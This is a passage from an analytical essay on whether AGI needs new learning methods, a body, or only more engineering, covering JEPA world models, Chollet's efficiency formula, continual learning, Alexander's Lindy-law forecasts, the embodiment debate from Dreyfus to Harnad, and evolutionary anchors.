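These results support the architecture but are little evidence about AGI. The system acted only in simulation, with a fixed camera and background, and the researchers used footage of real robots only to test the quality of its plans. The results are also most of what AMI Labs can show so far. All five authors list the company as an affiliation, whereas most earlier papers by its staff had ties to previous employers, as French Tech Journal's *AMI + JEPA* (2026) points out. One of those earlier papers introduced LeWorldModel, the single-level system that Zhang and colleagues built on. French Tech Journal puts its size at about 15 million weights,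 far fewer than a modern language model has.

The largest JEPA predictor so far came from LeCun's former employer, Meta. *RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2026) trained predictors with between 22 million and 8 billion weights on about 15,000 hours of robot video. Prediction error fell smoothly as training compute increased, much as it does for language models. In simulation, only models trained with more than 10²² FLOP could plan their way through tasks that involved handling objects. JEPAs therefore need compute too, and if LeCun is right about what to predict, he and the people who want more computing power disagree about how to use it.

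### Chollet's measure of learning efficiency

Chollet's 2019 definition of intelligence, as efficiency in acquiring new skills, comes with a formula. Without the terms that weight some tasks and some courses of training more heavily than others, it is roughly:

intelligence = average over tasks of (skill × generalisation difficulty) / (priors + experience)

Chollet measures everything except skill as an amount of information, defined through the shortest computer program that solves the task. Priors are the share of that program the system had before it began to practise. Generalisation difficulty is the share that a learner couldn't get from the simplest program that handles the practice examples. A task that only repeats the practice has a generalisation difficulty near zero, so even perfect performance on it adds almost nothing to a system's score.

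Experience is the relevant new information the system receives as it practises. Suppose two systems reach a skill of 1 on a task of difficulty 0.5, and both start with priors of 0.2. The first needs experience of 0.3, so it scores 0.5/(0.2 + 0.3), or 1, while the second needs 4.8 and scores 0.5/(0.2 + 4.8), or 0.1.

This way of counting clarifies LeCun's example of the teenage driver. Another hour on an empty motorway doesn't count once a system has learned all it can from empty motorways, so comparing 20 hours with billions of hours overstates the gap. If a system needs the same lesson many times, each repetition still counts. The teenager's 17 years of looking and walking count as priors, which lowers the teenager's score too. Nobody can work out the actual scores, because there is no general way to find the shortest program for a task. The formula is more useful as a guide to designing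 tests, which should give every system the same starting knowledge, few examples and tasks unlike the ones it practised on. Chollet's ARC puzzles are designed this way.

A machine could score badly by this measure because it needed an enormous amount of training, and still be able to do every job. Inefficiency is a barrier only if some jobs will never supply enough data. *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling*, a November 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that some won't. For instance, hardly any recordings of psychotherapy exist because of privacy, and in many occupations the situation changes before a slow learner could collect enough examples. This is a reasonable worry about particular jobs, but how far it extends depends on how much a model can carry over from what it already knows, and we can't tell that from the scarcity of data.

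### Learning that stops when training stops

In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton argued that a language model learns what a person would say, while an animal learns what happens when it acts. The animal can be surprised by the result and correct itself, throughout its life. Sutton suspects that language models, which absorb so much human knowledge, will become another case of the bitter lesson once systems can learn from their own experience.

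Reinforcement learning addresses part of this because it lets a model find methods nobody showed it, but that learning also ends when developers freeze the weights.

In *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, Steven Byrnes argues from four premises that copying people can't make up for frozen weights.

1. Real continual learning builds new concepts on top of other new concepts, and it does so by permanently changing the learner's weights. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, went from random play to expert play this way, and people do something similar over a career.
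2. A frozen language model has to handle new material with its activations, the temporary numbers that the network computes while reading.
3. The network has a fixed number of layers, so each time it produces a token it can take only a limited number of steps that depend on earlier steps.
4. Reproducing what a learner gains from millions of changes to its weights would take far more steps than that.

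Byrnes concludes that a model can imitate someone who has already studied category theory, a branch of abstract mathematics, but can't imitate someone spending years building a new field. He argues that the only practical way to get the results of a learning algorithm is to run it. A larger context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) stops the model from losing track of information, but he thinks building new knowledge is a separate problem.

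Byrnes illustrates this with linear algebra, the mathematics of matrices. Suppose developers removed every trace of the subject from a model's training text, then gave the trained model the textbooks to read. He predicts that it couldn't extend the subject. A sentence about eigenvectors makes sense only to someone who understands matrix multiplication, which requires knowing what a matrix is, and the model would have to work through that chain again for each token.

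A commenter objected that the model can write notes. It processes these notes from the first layer, so a conclusion that took every layer to reach can be the starting point for the next step. Byrnes replied that the notes are just more pages of a textbook, which the model reads with the same unchanged weights. The commenter answered that reinforcement learning could train a model to write explanations that it finds easy to absorb. Automating AI research might not require new concepts as deep as those of linear algebra, since the field's basic concepts are already in the training data.

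Byrnes shows convincingly that a frozen network has some limit of this kind, but not where the limit lies. He acknowledges that nobody has run the linear algebra experiment. His argument also doesn't cover systems that retrain themselves on what they have read, such as a language model with a learning loop added, because ordinary learning code would then be changing the weights. He warns readers not to take the argument as proof that language models can't reach superintelligence.

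JEPA systems have the same weakness. In *AdaJEPA*, Wang, Bounou and colleagues (2026), including LeCun, point out that developers usually freeze these world models too, and that plans can fail when conditions differ from those in training. Their version keeps adapting as it acts.

### Symbols, and how many researchers agree

A symbolic program stores "Paris is the capital of France" as a record it can look up exactly, and it can apply a rule such as x + y = y + x to any two numbers, including ones it has never processed before. A neural network stores information across billions of weights, which guarantees neither exact lookup nor that a rule will work on new numbers. In *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, Marcus calls for models of a changing world, kept in a long-term memory that a system can retrieve from reliably. Writing in 2022, he gave a 90% chance that AI needs a paradigm shift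 and an 80% chance that symbols will be part of it. Scott Alexander, whom he was debating, had given 60% and 34%.

The paradigm shift may already have begun by Marcus's own test. He would count it as one if developers made the language model a single component of a larger system with, for example, a memory of discrete statements that it could write to and read from. Many products now come close, because they save notes outside the network and let the model write and run programs. Marcus could fairly claim some credit for predicting this. But developers got there by adding tools to language models, so AI companies may need to change their approach very little to produce what Marcus would call a new paradigm.

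Doubts about present methods are common among researchers. In March 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) published a report by a panel of 24 researchers, along with a survey of 475 people, most of them academics. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that 76% of respondents thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI, and more than 60% saw a need for symbolic components. The question covered all current approaches, not only the language models in The Decoder's headline. AAAI also let people choose which topics to answer, and only 31% answered the one on embodied AI, so the 76% may come from a smaller group than 475. The figure shows that most respondents thought something was missing, but not when they expected anyone to find it.

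Two prominent researchers who share these doubts gave timelines in interviews with Patel in the autumn of 2025. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, put AGI about a decade away and listed continual learning among the missing pieces. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, said that models generalise much worse than people do and estimated that a system that learns as a person does was 5 to 20 years away. These interviews, Sutton's interview and Chollet's 2019 paper all came before the models of 2026, so they can't show whether those models changed anyone's mind. LeCun was still making the same argument in October 2026.

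### Does a missing method make AGI distant?

The need for a new method doesn't by itself show that AGI is far off, though many people assume it does. *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling* puts the chance of AGI by the end of 2032 below 1 in 1,000. Yet a footnote says that nobody has any idea when researchers will work out how AI can learn properly from video, one of the gaps on which the forecast depends. Without knowing when a method will arrive, nobody can be almost certain that it won't arrive in the next seven years.

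Alexander attacked the same step in May 2026, in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*. He asks how large the missing advance has to be. The last advance as large as the transformer, the network design behind language models, came in 2017, nine years earlier. The last one as large as deep learning was deep learning itself, which he dates to 2010, sixteen years earlier. He then applies Lindy's law to the wait for the next advance. Under this rule of thumb, the longer something has lasted, the longer it will probably go on.

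His figures follow from one assumption, that the present is a random moment in the gap between two advances. The fraction f of the gap that has already passed is then equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If nine years have passed, the whole gap is 9/f years. The remaining wait is at most r years if f is at least 9/(9 + r), so

P(wait ≤ r) = 1 − 9/(9 + r) = r/(9 + r)

For r = 3 this is 3/12, or 25%. The median wait is nine years. The table applies the same formula to deep learning and to multi-layer networks, which Alexander dates to 1967.

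| Chance that an equal advance has arrived | Transformer (9 years) | Deep learning (16 years) | Multi-layer networks (59 years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3 years | 5 years | 20 years |
| 50% | 9 years | 16 years | 59 years |
| 75% | 27 years | 48 years | 177 years |
| 90% | 81 years | 144 years | 531 years |

Alexander uses the 25% row for the transformer and deep learning, and concludes that even people who want a new paradigm should take seriously the possibility of AGI around 2030. The lower rows give much longer waits. A sceptic could quote the 10% chance of waiting more than 81 years as fairly as Alexander quotes the 25% chance of waiting less than three, and the distribution has such a long tail that the average wait is infinite.

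The forecast depends mostly on which past advance is used as the reference. Alexander's list of landmarks also includes test-time compute in 2024, which would give a 25% chance of an equal advance within eight months, whereas with multi-layer networks the same chance takes 20 years. Choosing between them requires knowing how big the missing piece is, which is what LeCun, Byrnes and Marcus are arguing about. The list is also debatable because it leaves out backpropagation, the method that calculates how to adjust each weight, which researchers took up widely in the 1980s. On Alexander's list, someone applying the rule in 1976, nine years after multi-layer networks, would have expected an even chance of the next landmark by 1985, but it came in 2010. The rule gives a wait that long about a 21% chance, so this doesn't refute it, but it shows that the rule allows a very wide range of dates.

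Alexander also assumes one advance is enough. If AGI needs two separate advances as big as the transformer, and researchers look for both at once, the chance of finding both within three years falls from 25% to about 6%, and the median wait rises from 9 years to 22. With three, the chance is under 2% and the median wait is 35 years. These figures hold only if the advances are independent. A single discovery might solve several problems at once, as whatever algorithm the brain uses presumably does, and a growing number of researchers could speed up all the advances.

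The time from an idea to a working system matters as well. Alexander grants that the transformer took five years to lead to ChatGPT, but thinks a new paradigm would move faster because companies now have the chips. JEPA doesn't fit that prediction well. LeCun proposed stacking JEPAs in 2022, at what *VJEPA* (2026) calls a conceptual level, and four years later the stack was solving simulated mazes. Most of that time went into working out how to train such a system, and more chips might not have shortened it much. Alexander also expects that if scaling stalls, companies will try existing proposals and get past the obstacle within months, which could happen, but only if one of them works.

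The estimate of a 25% chance within three years is therefore much less reliable than it sounds. The rule is more useful as an argument against near-certainty that AGI won't arrive soon. From mid-2026, it gives a 42% chance of another advance as big as the transformer by the end of 2032. On this calculation, the chance of AGI by then would fall below 1 in 1,000 only if AGI needed about eight such advances, all independent of one another. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel argues that current models lack the abilities they would need to be useful across the economy, but he still expects AGI within a decade or two.

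## The case that intelligence needs a body

Some researchers think a better learning algorithm would not be enough either, because intelligence needs a body. People mean four different things by this. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus claimed that thinking is partly a bodily skill. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, claimed in 1991 that intelligence develops only through acting on the world, and Linda Smith and Michael Gasser used research on babies to argue for a similar view in 2005. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad claimed in 1990 that symbols mean nothing to a system unless its senses and movements connect them with the things they stand for. In *The Path to AGI Goes through Embodiment* (2023), Tan and Jaiswal claim that only success in the physical world would convince people that a machine had general intelligence.

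Someone can accept one of these claims and reject the rest. Suppose a robot learned by acting for ten years, and engineers then moved its network to a computer without limbs. Its intelligence would have developed through acting, as Brooks requires, but the network could no longer pass Tan and Jaiswal's test.

### Thinking as a bodily skill

Dreyfus denies that people recognise patterns by checking them against a list of features, as AI programs of the 1960s often did. How a detail looks to a person depends on what they think the whole object is. A hazy film on an apple looks like moisture to someone who thinks the apple is fresh, and like dust to someone who thinks it is wax. Similarly, listeners hear the same sound wave as different speech sounds depending on the meaning they expect. Machines that sorted sounds by their features could handle between 20 and 100 distinct patterns. Beyond that,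 the categories were too close together to separate.

On this view, people form an expectation of the whole before they perceive the details, and that expectation has to be loose enough to change. Someone who expects water but drinks milk tastes neither for a moment. Once they recognize the drink as milk, they can tell whether it is sour.

Dreyfus, following the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty, locates such expectations in the body. Learner drivers follow rules slowly and awkwardly until driving becomes a bodily habit. To find out what silk feels like, a person has to learn how to move a hand across it. These skills also carry over from one part of the body to another, so a person can recognise a rough surface with a hand, a foot or a glance, without comparing lists of features from each.

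His last premise is that a digital computer can't have expectations of this kind, because it applies exact rules to fully specified data. If so, giving the computer wheels and an arm wouldn't help. He allows that engineers might succeed with components sufficiently like those of a human being. *Mind Over Machine* says he thought AI would need bodies and a society more or less like ours, and stresses that he did not think it impossible.

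Later progress has weakened the last premise. Phones now take dictation without having bodies, though Dreyfus thought further progress on such machines was unlikely. Neural networks do not need a programmer to list features for them, and how a language model processes each word depends on the words around it, which is at least part of what he thought digital computers could not manage. In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, Papert (1968) had already mocked Dreyfus's earlier argument that a computer could not move a mechanical arm fast enough to play ping-pong. Computers have since controlled arms that play it against people.

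Dreyfus even described a way for such a machine to learn. He suggested that a person thrashes about at random, happens to touch something, and builds up a skill with no principle except "Do that again." Reinforcement learning works in much the same way, and it runs on digital computers. His account of how people acquire skills may still be right, but it no longer gives much reason to think that a machine must learn them in the same way or with the same parts.

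### How a body can do part of the work

Dreyfus was right to complain that calculating every movement is difficult. Two points on a person's body, such as an ear and the middle of the back, can be close together but take quite different movements to reach. He repeated a rumour that an elaborate robot arm built at MIT by 1965 had still not moved, because nobody had managed to program it.

A well-designed body can make some of this calculation unnecessary. The standard example is the passive dynamic walker, which the engineer Tad McGeer described in 1990. It has legs but no motor, sensors or computer, and it walks down a gentle slope with a humanlike gait. Each leg swings forward like a pendulum, and gravity replaces the energy the machine loses when a foot lands.

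The machine also keeps to a steady speed. A simple model shows why. Picture a wheel with no rim that rolls downhill on the tips of its spokes, with all its weight at the hub. Each spoke acts as a leg. Let θ be the angle between neighbouring spokes and v the speed of the hub just before a spoke lands. The landing stops any motion along the new spoke, which cuts the speed to v cos θ. The hub then ends up lower by a height h at the next landing, so gravity adds 2gh to the square of the speed, where g is the acceleration due to gravity:

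v²(next landing) = v² cos²θ + 2gh

If θ is 30 degrees, each landing removes a quarter of v², and the slope adds back the same amount every time. A wheel that rolls too fast therefore loses more than it gains and slows down, while one that rolls too slowly speeds up if it is fast enough to get over the next spoke. After five steps, about three-quarters of a push's effect on v² is gone. The machine's shape regulates its speed, which an engineer could otherwise do with a speed sensor, a motor and a program.

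This also saves energy. *Position* (Paolo, Gonzalez-Billandon and Kégl, 2024) cites research in which robots became significantly more efficient when their controllers were more closely integrated with the dynamics of their bodies. But the walker can't turn, stop or climb, and a computer could calculate the same steps using more energy. The example shows that a good body simplifies control, but gives no reason to think that a system without legs would be worse at planning a budget or proving a theorem.

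### Intelligence that develops through acting

Brooks made a stronger claim, partly in reaction to how AI researchers had been building robots. Their programs usually built a complete model of the surroundings, planned a route through it and only then moved the robot. In the 1980s the American military research agency DARPA paid for a vehicle that would drive itself along a paved road. The first programs tried to reconstruct the road in three dimensions and produced absurd results. Teams at the contractor Martin Marietta and at Carnegie Mellon University dropped the reconstruction and wrote programs that found the road in the camera image and steered to stay on it, which worked.

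Brooks built walking robots modelled on insects. According to *What General Intelligence Requires* (Bakshi, 2026), he argued that intelligence emerges when sensors and motors work in a loop with their surroundings, so it was a mistake to build the reasoning separately. The argument assumes that real surroundings are too messy to model in full, and that a creature can often avoid modelling them by looking again. It also assumes that higher abilities grow out of this loop, which the road-following vehicle does not show. Brooks wrote that the way human minds are organised is clearly sufficient for intelligence, but that nobody knew whether it was necessary.

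Smith and Gasser took their evidence from babies, who see, hear and touch the same event at once, explore before they have any particular goal, and learn from the people around them. They concluded that starting out as a baby in a physical and social world is crucial to flexible intelligence. Paolo and colleagues draw on this work to contrast people, who learn from a sequence of experiences they partly bring about, with present AI networks, which learn from shuffled examples that somebody else collected.

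### Held and Hein's kittens

Paolo and colleagues also cite a 1963 experiment by Richard Held and Alan Hein that separated acting from merely seeing. Held and Hein kept most of their ten pairs of kittens in darkness until they were strong enough for the apparatus. Each pair then spent three hours a day inside a drum with striped walls. One kitten wore a harness and walked around a central post. Its partner rode in a small gondola at the other end of a beam, and pulleys made the gondola copy the first kitten's turns and steps. Both kittens therefore saw the stripes move in much the same way, but only the walking kitten caused the movement.

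Held and Hein then lowered each kitten towards a table to see whether it put out its paws, and moved an object towards its face to see whether it blinked. They also let it choose whether to step down onto glass over a shallow drop or a deep one. The active kittens behaved normally. The passive kittens did not put out their paws or avoid the deep side, although their pupils reacted to light and their eyes followed moving objects. After two days of running free in a lit room, they passed the tests too.

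Paolo and colleagues take this to show that interaction is vital in shaping cognitive abilities, a broader claim than Held and Hein tested. All three tests ask whether an animal can use sight to guide a movement, so it isn't surprising that kittens need practice at moving. The passive kittens may also have wrongly learned that sight was no use for guiding their limbs, because the changes in their view had nothing to do with how they moved their legs.

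The experiment did not test adults who learned to connect sight with movement before becoming paralysed, and its results do not transfer easily to machines. A passive kitten had no access to the signals from its partner's brain to its partner's muscles, but a machine can have the equivalent. LeCun's JEPA predictors take actions as inputs, so they can learn what an action does from another robot's recordings. The experiment is good evidence that a kitten needs to find out what its movements do. A machine may be able to find this out without making the movements itself, although it would then be limited to actions that somebody had recorded.

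### How symbols get their meaning

Harnad's argument is about meaning, and it would apply even to a machine that learned very fast. Computer programs manipulate symbols, and people interpret the results. Harnad asked how symbols could mean something to the system itself, a question now known as the symbol grounding problem. His best-known illustration, which Bakshi repeats, is a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Someone who knows no Chinese can look up a word, then look up the words in its definition, and go on forever without learning what any of them refers to.

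The argument has three premises. A purely symbolic system connects its symbols only with other symbols. Definitions can't go on forever, so some symbols must get their meaning in another way. The only other way is through a capacity to sense, sort and identify things. Harnad thought that only some words need to be grounded directly in this way. A system that can recognise horses and stripes can learn from a description that a zebra is a striped horse, and then recognise a zebra the first time it sees one. A fairly small stock of grounded words could therefore support a large vocabulary.

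Most of the disagreement is about the last premise. Some philosophers and AI researchers think a rich enough network of relations between words can determine what the words refer to, and they cite the performance of language models and of people who lack one or more senses. Those who accept the premise still have to explain what counts as a link. According to Bakshi, Harnad argued in 2024 that training a model on pictures only replaces the Chinese–Chinese dictionary with a Chinese–image one, because the model encodes the pictures statistically too.

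This seems too strict. Light from a lemon produces signals in a camera much as it does in an eye, and the brain also has to turn the eye's signals into something it can use. If encoding the signals breaks the link to the lemon for the camera, it is hard to see why it doesn't for the eye. Harnad has a stronger argument about action. A system that can find the lemon in a bowl and hand it over has a connection with lemons that a collection of captioned photographs lacks. But some robots can already do this with familiar objects, using vision-language-action models, which are networks that take images and instructions and output robot movements. So the grounding argument counts mainly against systems trained only on text.

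Bakshi objects that these robots learn in the wrong order. Their developers start with a network trained on text and pictures from the internet and add bodily experience at the end, whereas a child handles cups long before learning the word "cup". This is true, but the grounding problem is about whether a symbol is connected to a thing, and the order in which the connections form makes no obvious difference to that. The order matters only if, as Smith and Gasser thought, good concepts have to grow out of early experience.

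### Uses that nobody can list

In 2022, Andrea Roli, Johannes Jaeger and Stuart Kauffman made a more ambitious argument about affordances, the psychologist James Gibson's term for what a thing or situation allows a creature to do. A screwdriver turns screws, but it can also open a tin of paint, wedge a door or scrape off putty. Its other uses depend on what someone needs and what else is nearby, so it has no definite number of uses. The uses also don't follow from one another, since someone who knows that a screwdriver opens tins cannot deduce that it can wedge a door.

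Roli and colleagues conclude that no algorithm can list the uses of things in advance, and that a program can work only with the possibilities in its designers' description of the world. Organisms constantly find new uses for things because they have goals of their own, beginning with staying alive. If general intelligence includes this ability, no algorithm will have general intelligence. Paolo and colleagues are more optimistic about machines. They use the same idea to argue that AI needs a body, because they think a system can learn what it can do with things only by interacting with them.

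The best reply is that nobody needs a list of uses. A person whose door keeps swinging shut looks around for something thin and stiff, tries it, and keeps it there if it works. A program can search in the same way, by trying movements, without any description of uses. An arm with seven joints that can each move to ten positions has 10⁷⁰ possible sequences of ten moves. That number is finite, and some of the sequences wedge the door open, whether or not any designer thought of it. Nobody could try them all, so the program has to learn where to look. This may be very difficult, but it is the kind of efficiency problem that people who want better algorithms are already working on.

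Roli and colleagues could answer that the program must still recognise a good result, and that it can do this only because its designers gave it a goal. That is fair, but it is a point about goals rather than lists. Designers can set a goal, such as keeping the door open, and still leave the means entirely to the machine. The remaining argument for bodies is a practical one, since the easiest way to find out whether a screwdriver will hold a door is to try it.

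### What would count as proof

Tan and Jaiswal start from the lack of an agreed test for AGI, which leaves experts to judge whether a system qualifies. Neither superhuman chess nor GPT-4's exam results persuaded them. Written tests of common sense might persuade some. But Tan and Jaiswal predict that most discerning researchers will remain unconvinced until an AI has operated a robot through a long period of live, uncontrolled interaction. They reason that the physical world is unpredictable and never repeats itself exactly, and that an emergency can require any ability a person has.

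This is sensible advice about testing, because developers can't train a system on the answers to events that haven't happened yet. But as a prediction about what would persuade people, it has already partly failed. Wilson, who spoke only of work on paper, and the essay in *Nature* both announced AGI without waiting for a robot. The prediction does fit LeCun, who is still unconvinced and lists things no robot can do. But people's demand for better evidence doesn't show that the ability is missing.

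Tan and Jaiswal offer separate reasons for thinking that AGI requires a body. One is that language gives only an interpretation of the world and leaves out most of it. A system asked whether a banana is ripe enough to eat would have to rely on the fact that other people have eaten bananas of that colour without harm. This is correct, but people also rely on others' experience. Most people know not to eat a death cap mushroom, although very few have tried one.

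### The case since 2025

Benjamin Spiegel, a doctoral student at Brown University, applies the argument to newer models in *AGI Is Not Multimodal* (The Gradient, June 2025). Multimodal models handle text, images and sometimes actions, so the complaint that they have only words no longer applies. Spiegel objects that developers train separate parts for each kind of data and then join them, which he thinks is a poor way to form coherent concepts. He also argues that the models copy concepts that people took many thousands of years to develop, and don't learn to form new ones. He would prefer one system of perception for text, pictures and video, and one system of action for writing, handling objects and moving around.

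Spiegel also disputes that predicting text teaches a model to understand the physical world. Researchers had trained a network on sequences of legal moves in the board game Othello and found that they could read the position of the pieces from its internal numbers. Spiegel replies that people can play a whole game of Othello with pen and paper but can't sweep a floor that way. He adds that a list of moves completely determines the position on an Othello board, whereas no description captures the complete state of a kitchen. The network had also learned shortcuts that don't hold in every game, such as treating one square as empty if its name had not appeared before another's in the list of moves.

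The Gradient's essay makes a good point about kitchens, but its conclusion that symbol manipulation can't solve many physical problems confuses two meanings of "symbol". Although words leave out much of what a robot needs to know to sweep a floor, the numbers that its computer receives from cameras and joints and sends to motors are symbols too. Spiegel says that the multimodal strategy will fail in the near term, but he doesn't claim to have found an impassable barrier, and he says that the hardest mathematical part of the problem is already solved.

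In *NeuroAI and Beyond*, the report of an August 2025 meeting of neuroscientists and engineers, Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues (2026) hypothesise that embodiment is necessary for general intelligence, though perhaps not sufficient. Their main reason is that every agent that everyone agrees is intelligent has a body. They add that the complex behaviour of octopuses, dolphins and chimpanzees is continuous with the more advanced behaviour of humans, which suggests that human intelligence developed from bodily intelligence.

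All agreed examples of intelligence have bodies, but they also have cells, a metabolism and ancestors, and the examples don't show which of these features intelligence needs. Before aeroplanes existed, someone could have used the same argument to claim that flight needs feathers. Evolutionary continuity is better evidence about how intelligence arose on Earth than about how engineers might build it.

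In July 2026, Bakshi, who works at a law firm in New Delhi, reviewed the evidence for embodiment as one of 23 constraints on general intelligence. He cites the neurologist Antonio Damasio's patients, who could still reason logically but made systematically bad decisions after losing access to signals from their bodies. This suggests that people use bodily feelings to judge what matters. A machine would also need some way to judge what matters, but these cases can't show that it needs a body to do so.

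He accepts that human concepts draw heavily on sensing and moving, but says the strong claim that a system without a body can't achieve general intelligence "goes beyond the available evidence". He makes only the moderate claim that a body provides mental structures that training on language alone cannot. This is hard to reconcile with his rule of listing a constraint only if any general intelligence would need it, since by his own assessment nobody has shown that for embodiment. Even the moderate claim is an objection only to training on language alone, because a model trained on video and recorded actions gets more than language without having a body.

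### Whether a simulated body would be enough

A simulated body is far cheaper than a robot, and thousands of copies can practise at the same time without breaking anything. Whether a simulated body would be enough depends on which version of the claim that intelligence needs a body is under discussion.

| Claim | Would a simulated body satisfy it? |
|---|---|
| Thinking is partly a bodily skill (Dreyfus) | No, since a digital computer would run both the mind and the body |
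| Intelligence develops only through acting (Brooks; Smith and Gasser) | Yes in principle, if the simulated world is rich enough |
| Symbols need links through sensing and movement (Harnad) | For simulated things yes, for real ones only after a transfer to real sensors |
| Only physical success would convince people (Tan and Jaiswal) | No |

Brooks himself wanted physical robots. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni replied in *Intelligence without Robots* that robots are neither necessary nor sufficient as a basis for AI research, even for someone who wants to study complete agents in real surroundings. He suggested using operating systems and databases, where experiments are cheaper and easier to repeat. These are real surroundings, not simulations, so a program that deletes a file has to deal with the file being gone. Today's AI agents already act in such surroundings when they write code,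 run it and check the results.

Many supporters of embodiment now also accept that a body need not be a robot. Fellous and colleagues allow an embodied system to be simulated, and Paolo and colleagues count a network router that learns from the traffic passing through it as embodied. Definitions this broad make the claim that AGI needs a body more plausible, but they also make it a much weaker objection to present research, because a software company can meet them without building a robot.

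Efimov, Dubrovsky and Matveev keep the stricter requirement in *What's Stopping Us Achieving Artificial General Intelligence?* (2023). They define AGI as a robot's ability to learn and act in both virtual and physical settings, with and without words, so a system that operated only in simulation would not qualify, however intelligent it was. This conclusion follows from their definition, and people who define AGI in purely cognitive terms have no reason to accept it.

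Harnad's claim is the hardest of the four to settle. A system that squeezes simulated lemons has connected the word "lemon" with a yellow shape that resists pressure, but the simulation contains no sourness unless a programmer put it there. If engineers connect the system to a real camera and hand, it will be able to apply the word to real lemons to the extent that the simulation resembled them. Bakshi notes that skills learned in simulation transfer imperfectly even when developers vary the simulated physics, because no finite set of variations covers everything that happens in the real world. Physical work may therefore require some practice with real objects, though it could be much less than a child gets.

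## The case that it is an engineering problem of nurture and selection

Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, expected learning machines to manage without legs and perhaps without eyes. *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) treats building a thinking machine mainly as a programming problem. Turing guessed that a program that could pass for a person in written conversation would need no more than about a billion binary digits. He wrote about a thousand digits a day, so sixty programmers working at his rate could finish in fifty years if they discarded nothing, but he wanted a faster method.

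Turing suggested writing a program that simulates a child's mind and then educating it. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with little mechanism and lots of blank sheets, and so fairly easy to program. The first machine would probably learn poorly, so the experimenter would teach one, see how well it learned, then try another. He compared this process to evolution, with the machine's structure corresponding to hereditary material, changes to the structure to mutations, and the experimenter's judgement to natural selection.

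He expected this to be faster than evolution because survival is a slow way to compare designs, and because an experimenter does not have to rely on random mutations. Someone who can trace a weakness to its cause can probably think of a change that will fix it. If a machine keeps losing the start of a lesson, for example, an engineer can enlarge its memory, whereas a species has to wait for a helpful mutation.

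Turing also noticed that a pupil taught only by reward and punishment receives no more information than the number of rewards and punishments. A child who had to discover the text of the poem "Casabianca" by guessing, with a blow for each wrong guess, would receive a great many blows. He therefore wanted an "unemotional" channel, such as language, to carry most of the teaching. Language model training fits this advice quite well. A pass or fail at the end of a 10,000-token attempt carries at most one bit of information. Predicting 10,000 tokens of text with an average loss of 3.0 nats per token gives a network about 43,000 bits it had not predicted, though much of that is unimportant detail of wording.

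As for the body, Turing thought Helen Keller's education showed that teaching works as long as teacher and pupil can communicate in both directions by some means. Keller could neither see nor hear, but she could touch and move, so her case shows that a learner can do without some senses, but not that it can do without a body. Turing wrote that one could start with something abstract like chess, or buy the machine the best sense organs available and teach it English. He thought researchers should try both.

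### Evolution as an existence proof

People who call AGI an engineering problem often point out that evolution has already produced general intelligence without any understanding of what it is. Engineers do understand something, so they should be able to do it too. Moravec made this argument, as did the philosopher David Chalmers. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, broke it into premises:

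1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If so, producing it is not extremely hard for an evolutionary process.
3. If that is not extremely hard, building a machine with human-level intelligence is not extremely hard for engineers.
4. If it is not extremely hard, engineers will probably do it before long.

The third premise relies on a belief in engineers' ability, which needs its own evidence. Another version of the argument replaces that belief with the claim that computers will soon be fast enough to rerun evolution. Shulman and Bostrom's main objection is to the second premise, which both versions need.

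Even if intelligence is so hard to evolve that it appears on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life, anyone who wonders about the odds lives on a planet where it appeared. Similarly, if the organisers of a lottery questioned only the winners, everyone they asked would have won, however rare winning was. So we may be unable to infer anything about how hard intelligence is to evolve from the fact that humans did.

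Whether it does reveal something depends on an unsettled dispute about how to reason from one's own existence. In one thought experiment, a fair coin decides how many people exist. Heads creates ten people in numbered rooms, tails creates a thousand, and you find yourself in one of the first ten rooms. Under the self-sampling assumption, you reason as if you were a random member of whichever group exists. Everyone is in the first ten rooms after heads but only 1% are after tails, so the probability of heads is 100/101. Under the self-indication assumption, you first favour hypotheses in proportion to the number of people in them, which makes tails a hundred times as likely as heads before you see the room number. Seeing the number then favours heads by the same factor, so the odds are even.

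For planets, self-sampling gives the sceptical answer, since every evolved observer finds that intelligence evolved, whether it was easy or hard. Self-indication gives absurdly strong support to the opposite answer. Someone who starts out thinking easy and hard evolution equally likely ends up thinking easy evolution 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as likely. Shulman and Bostrom calculate that anyone who accepts this assumption should bet ten billion dollars against a cent on easy evolution, even if the biological evidence pointed strongly the other way. Because this confidence does not depend on any biological evidence, the argument is a weak basis for an engineering plan.

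Biology provides some evidence that abilities such as memory and tool use are not extraordinarily hard to evolve. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago, and octopuses evolved large nervous systems, memory and tool use separately. Crows did something similar, and one named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Human observers would exist whether or not octopuses were clever, so an observer selection effect cannot explain the cleverness of octopuses.

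But all these animals inherited neurons from the same ancestor, and evolving neurons may have been the improbable step. The step from crow-level to human-level intelligence also happened only once, perhaps because people now occupy the niche. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the evolutionary record rules out many ways in which intelligence could be hard to evolve, but is still consistent with its being extremely hard. Engineers have since built language models that can do algebra, which no octopus can, so their work is probably better evidence than evolution about the step to human-level intelligence.

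### The cost of repeating evolution

Cotra's evolution anchor puts a number on rerunning the process. Nuño Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the "evolutionary anchor" of Ajeya Cotra's report*, reproduces her calculation. Animals have had neurons for about 600 million years, or roughly 10¹⁶ seconds. Cotra took a nematode worm as the average ancestor, with a nervous system that performs 10⁴ FLOP/s, and assumed that 10²¹ such creatures were alive at any time:

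10¹⁶ s × 10²¹ animals × 10⁴ FLOP/s = 10⁴¹ FLOP

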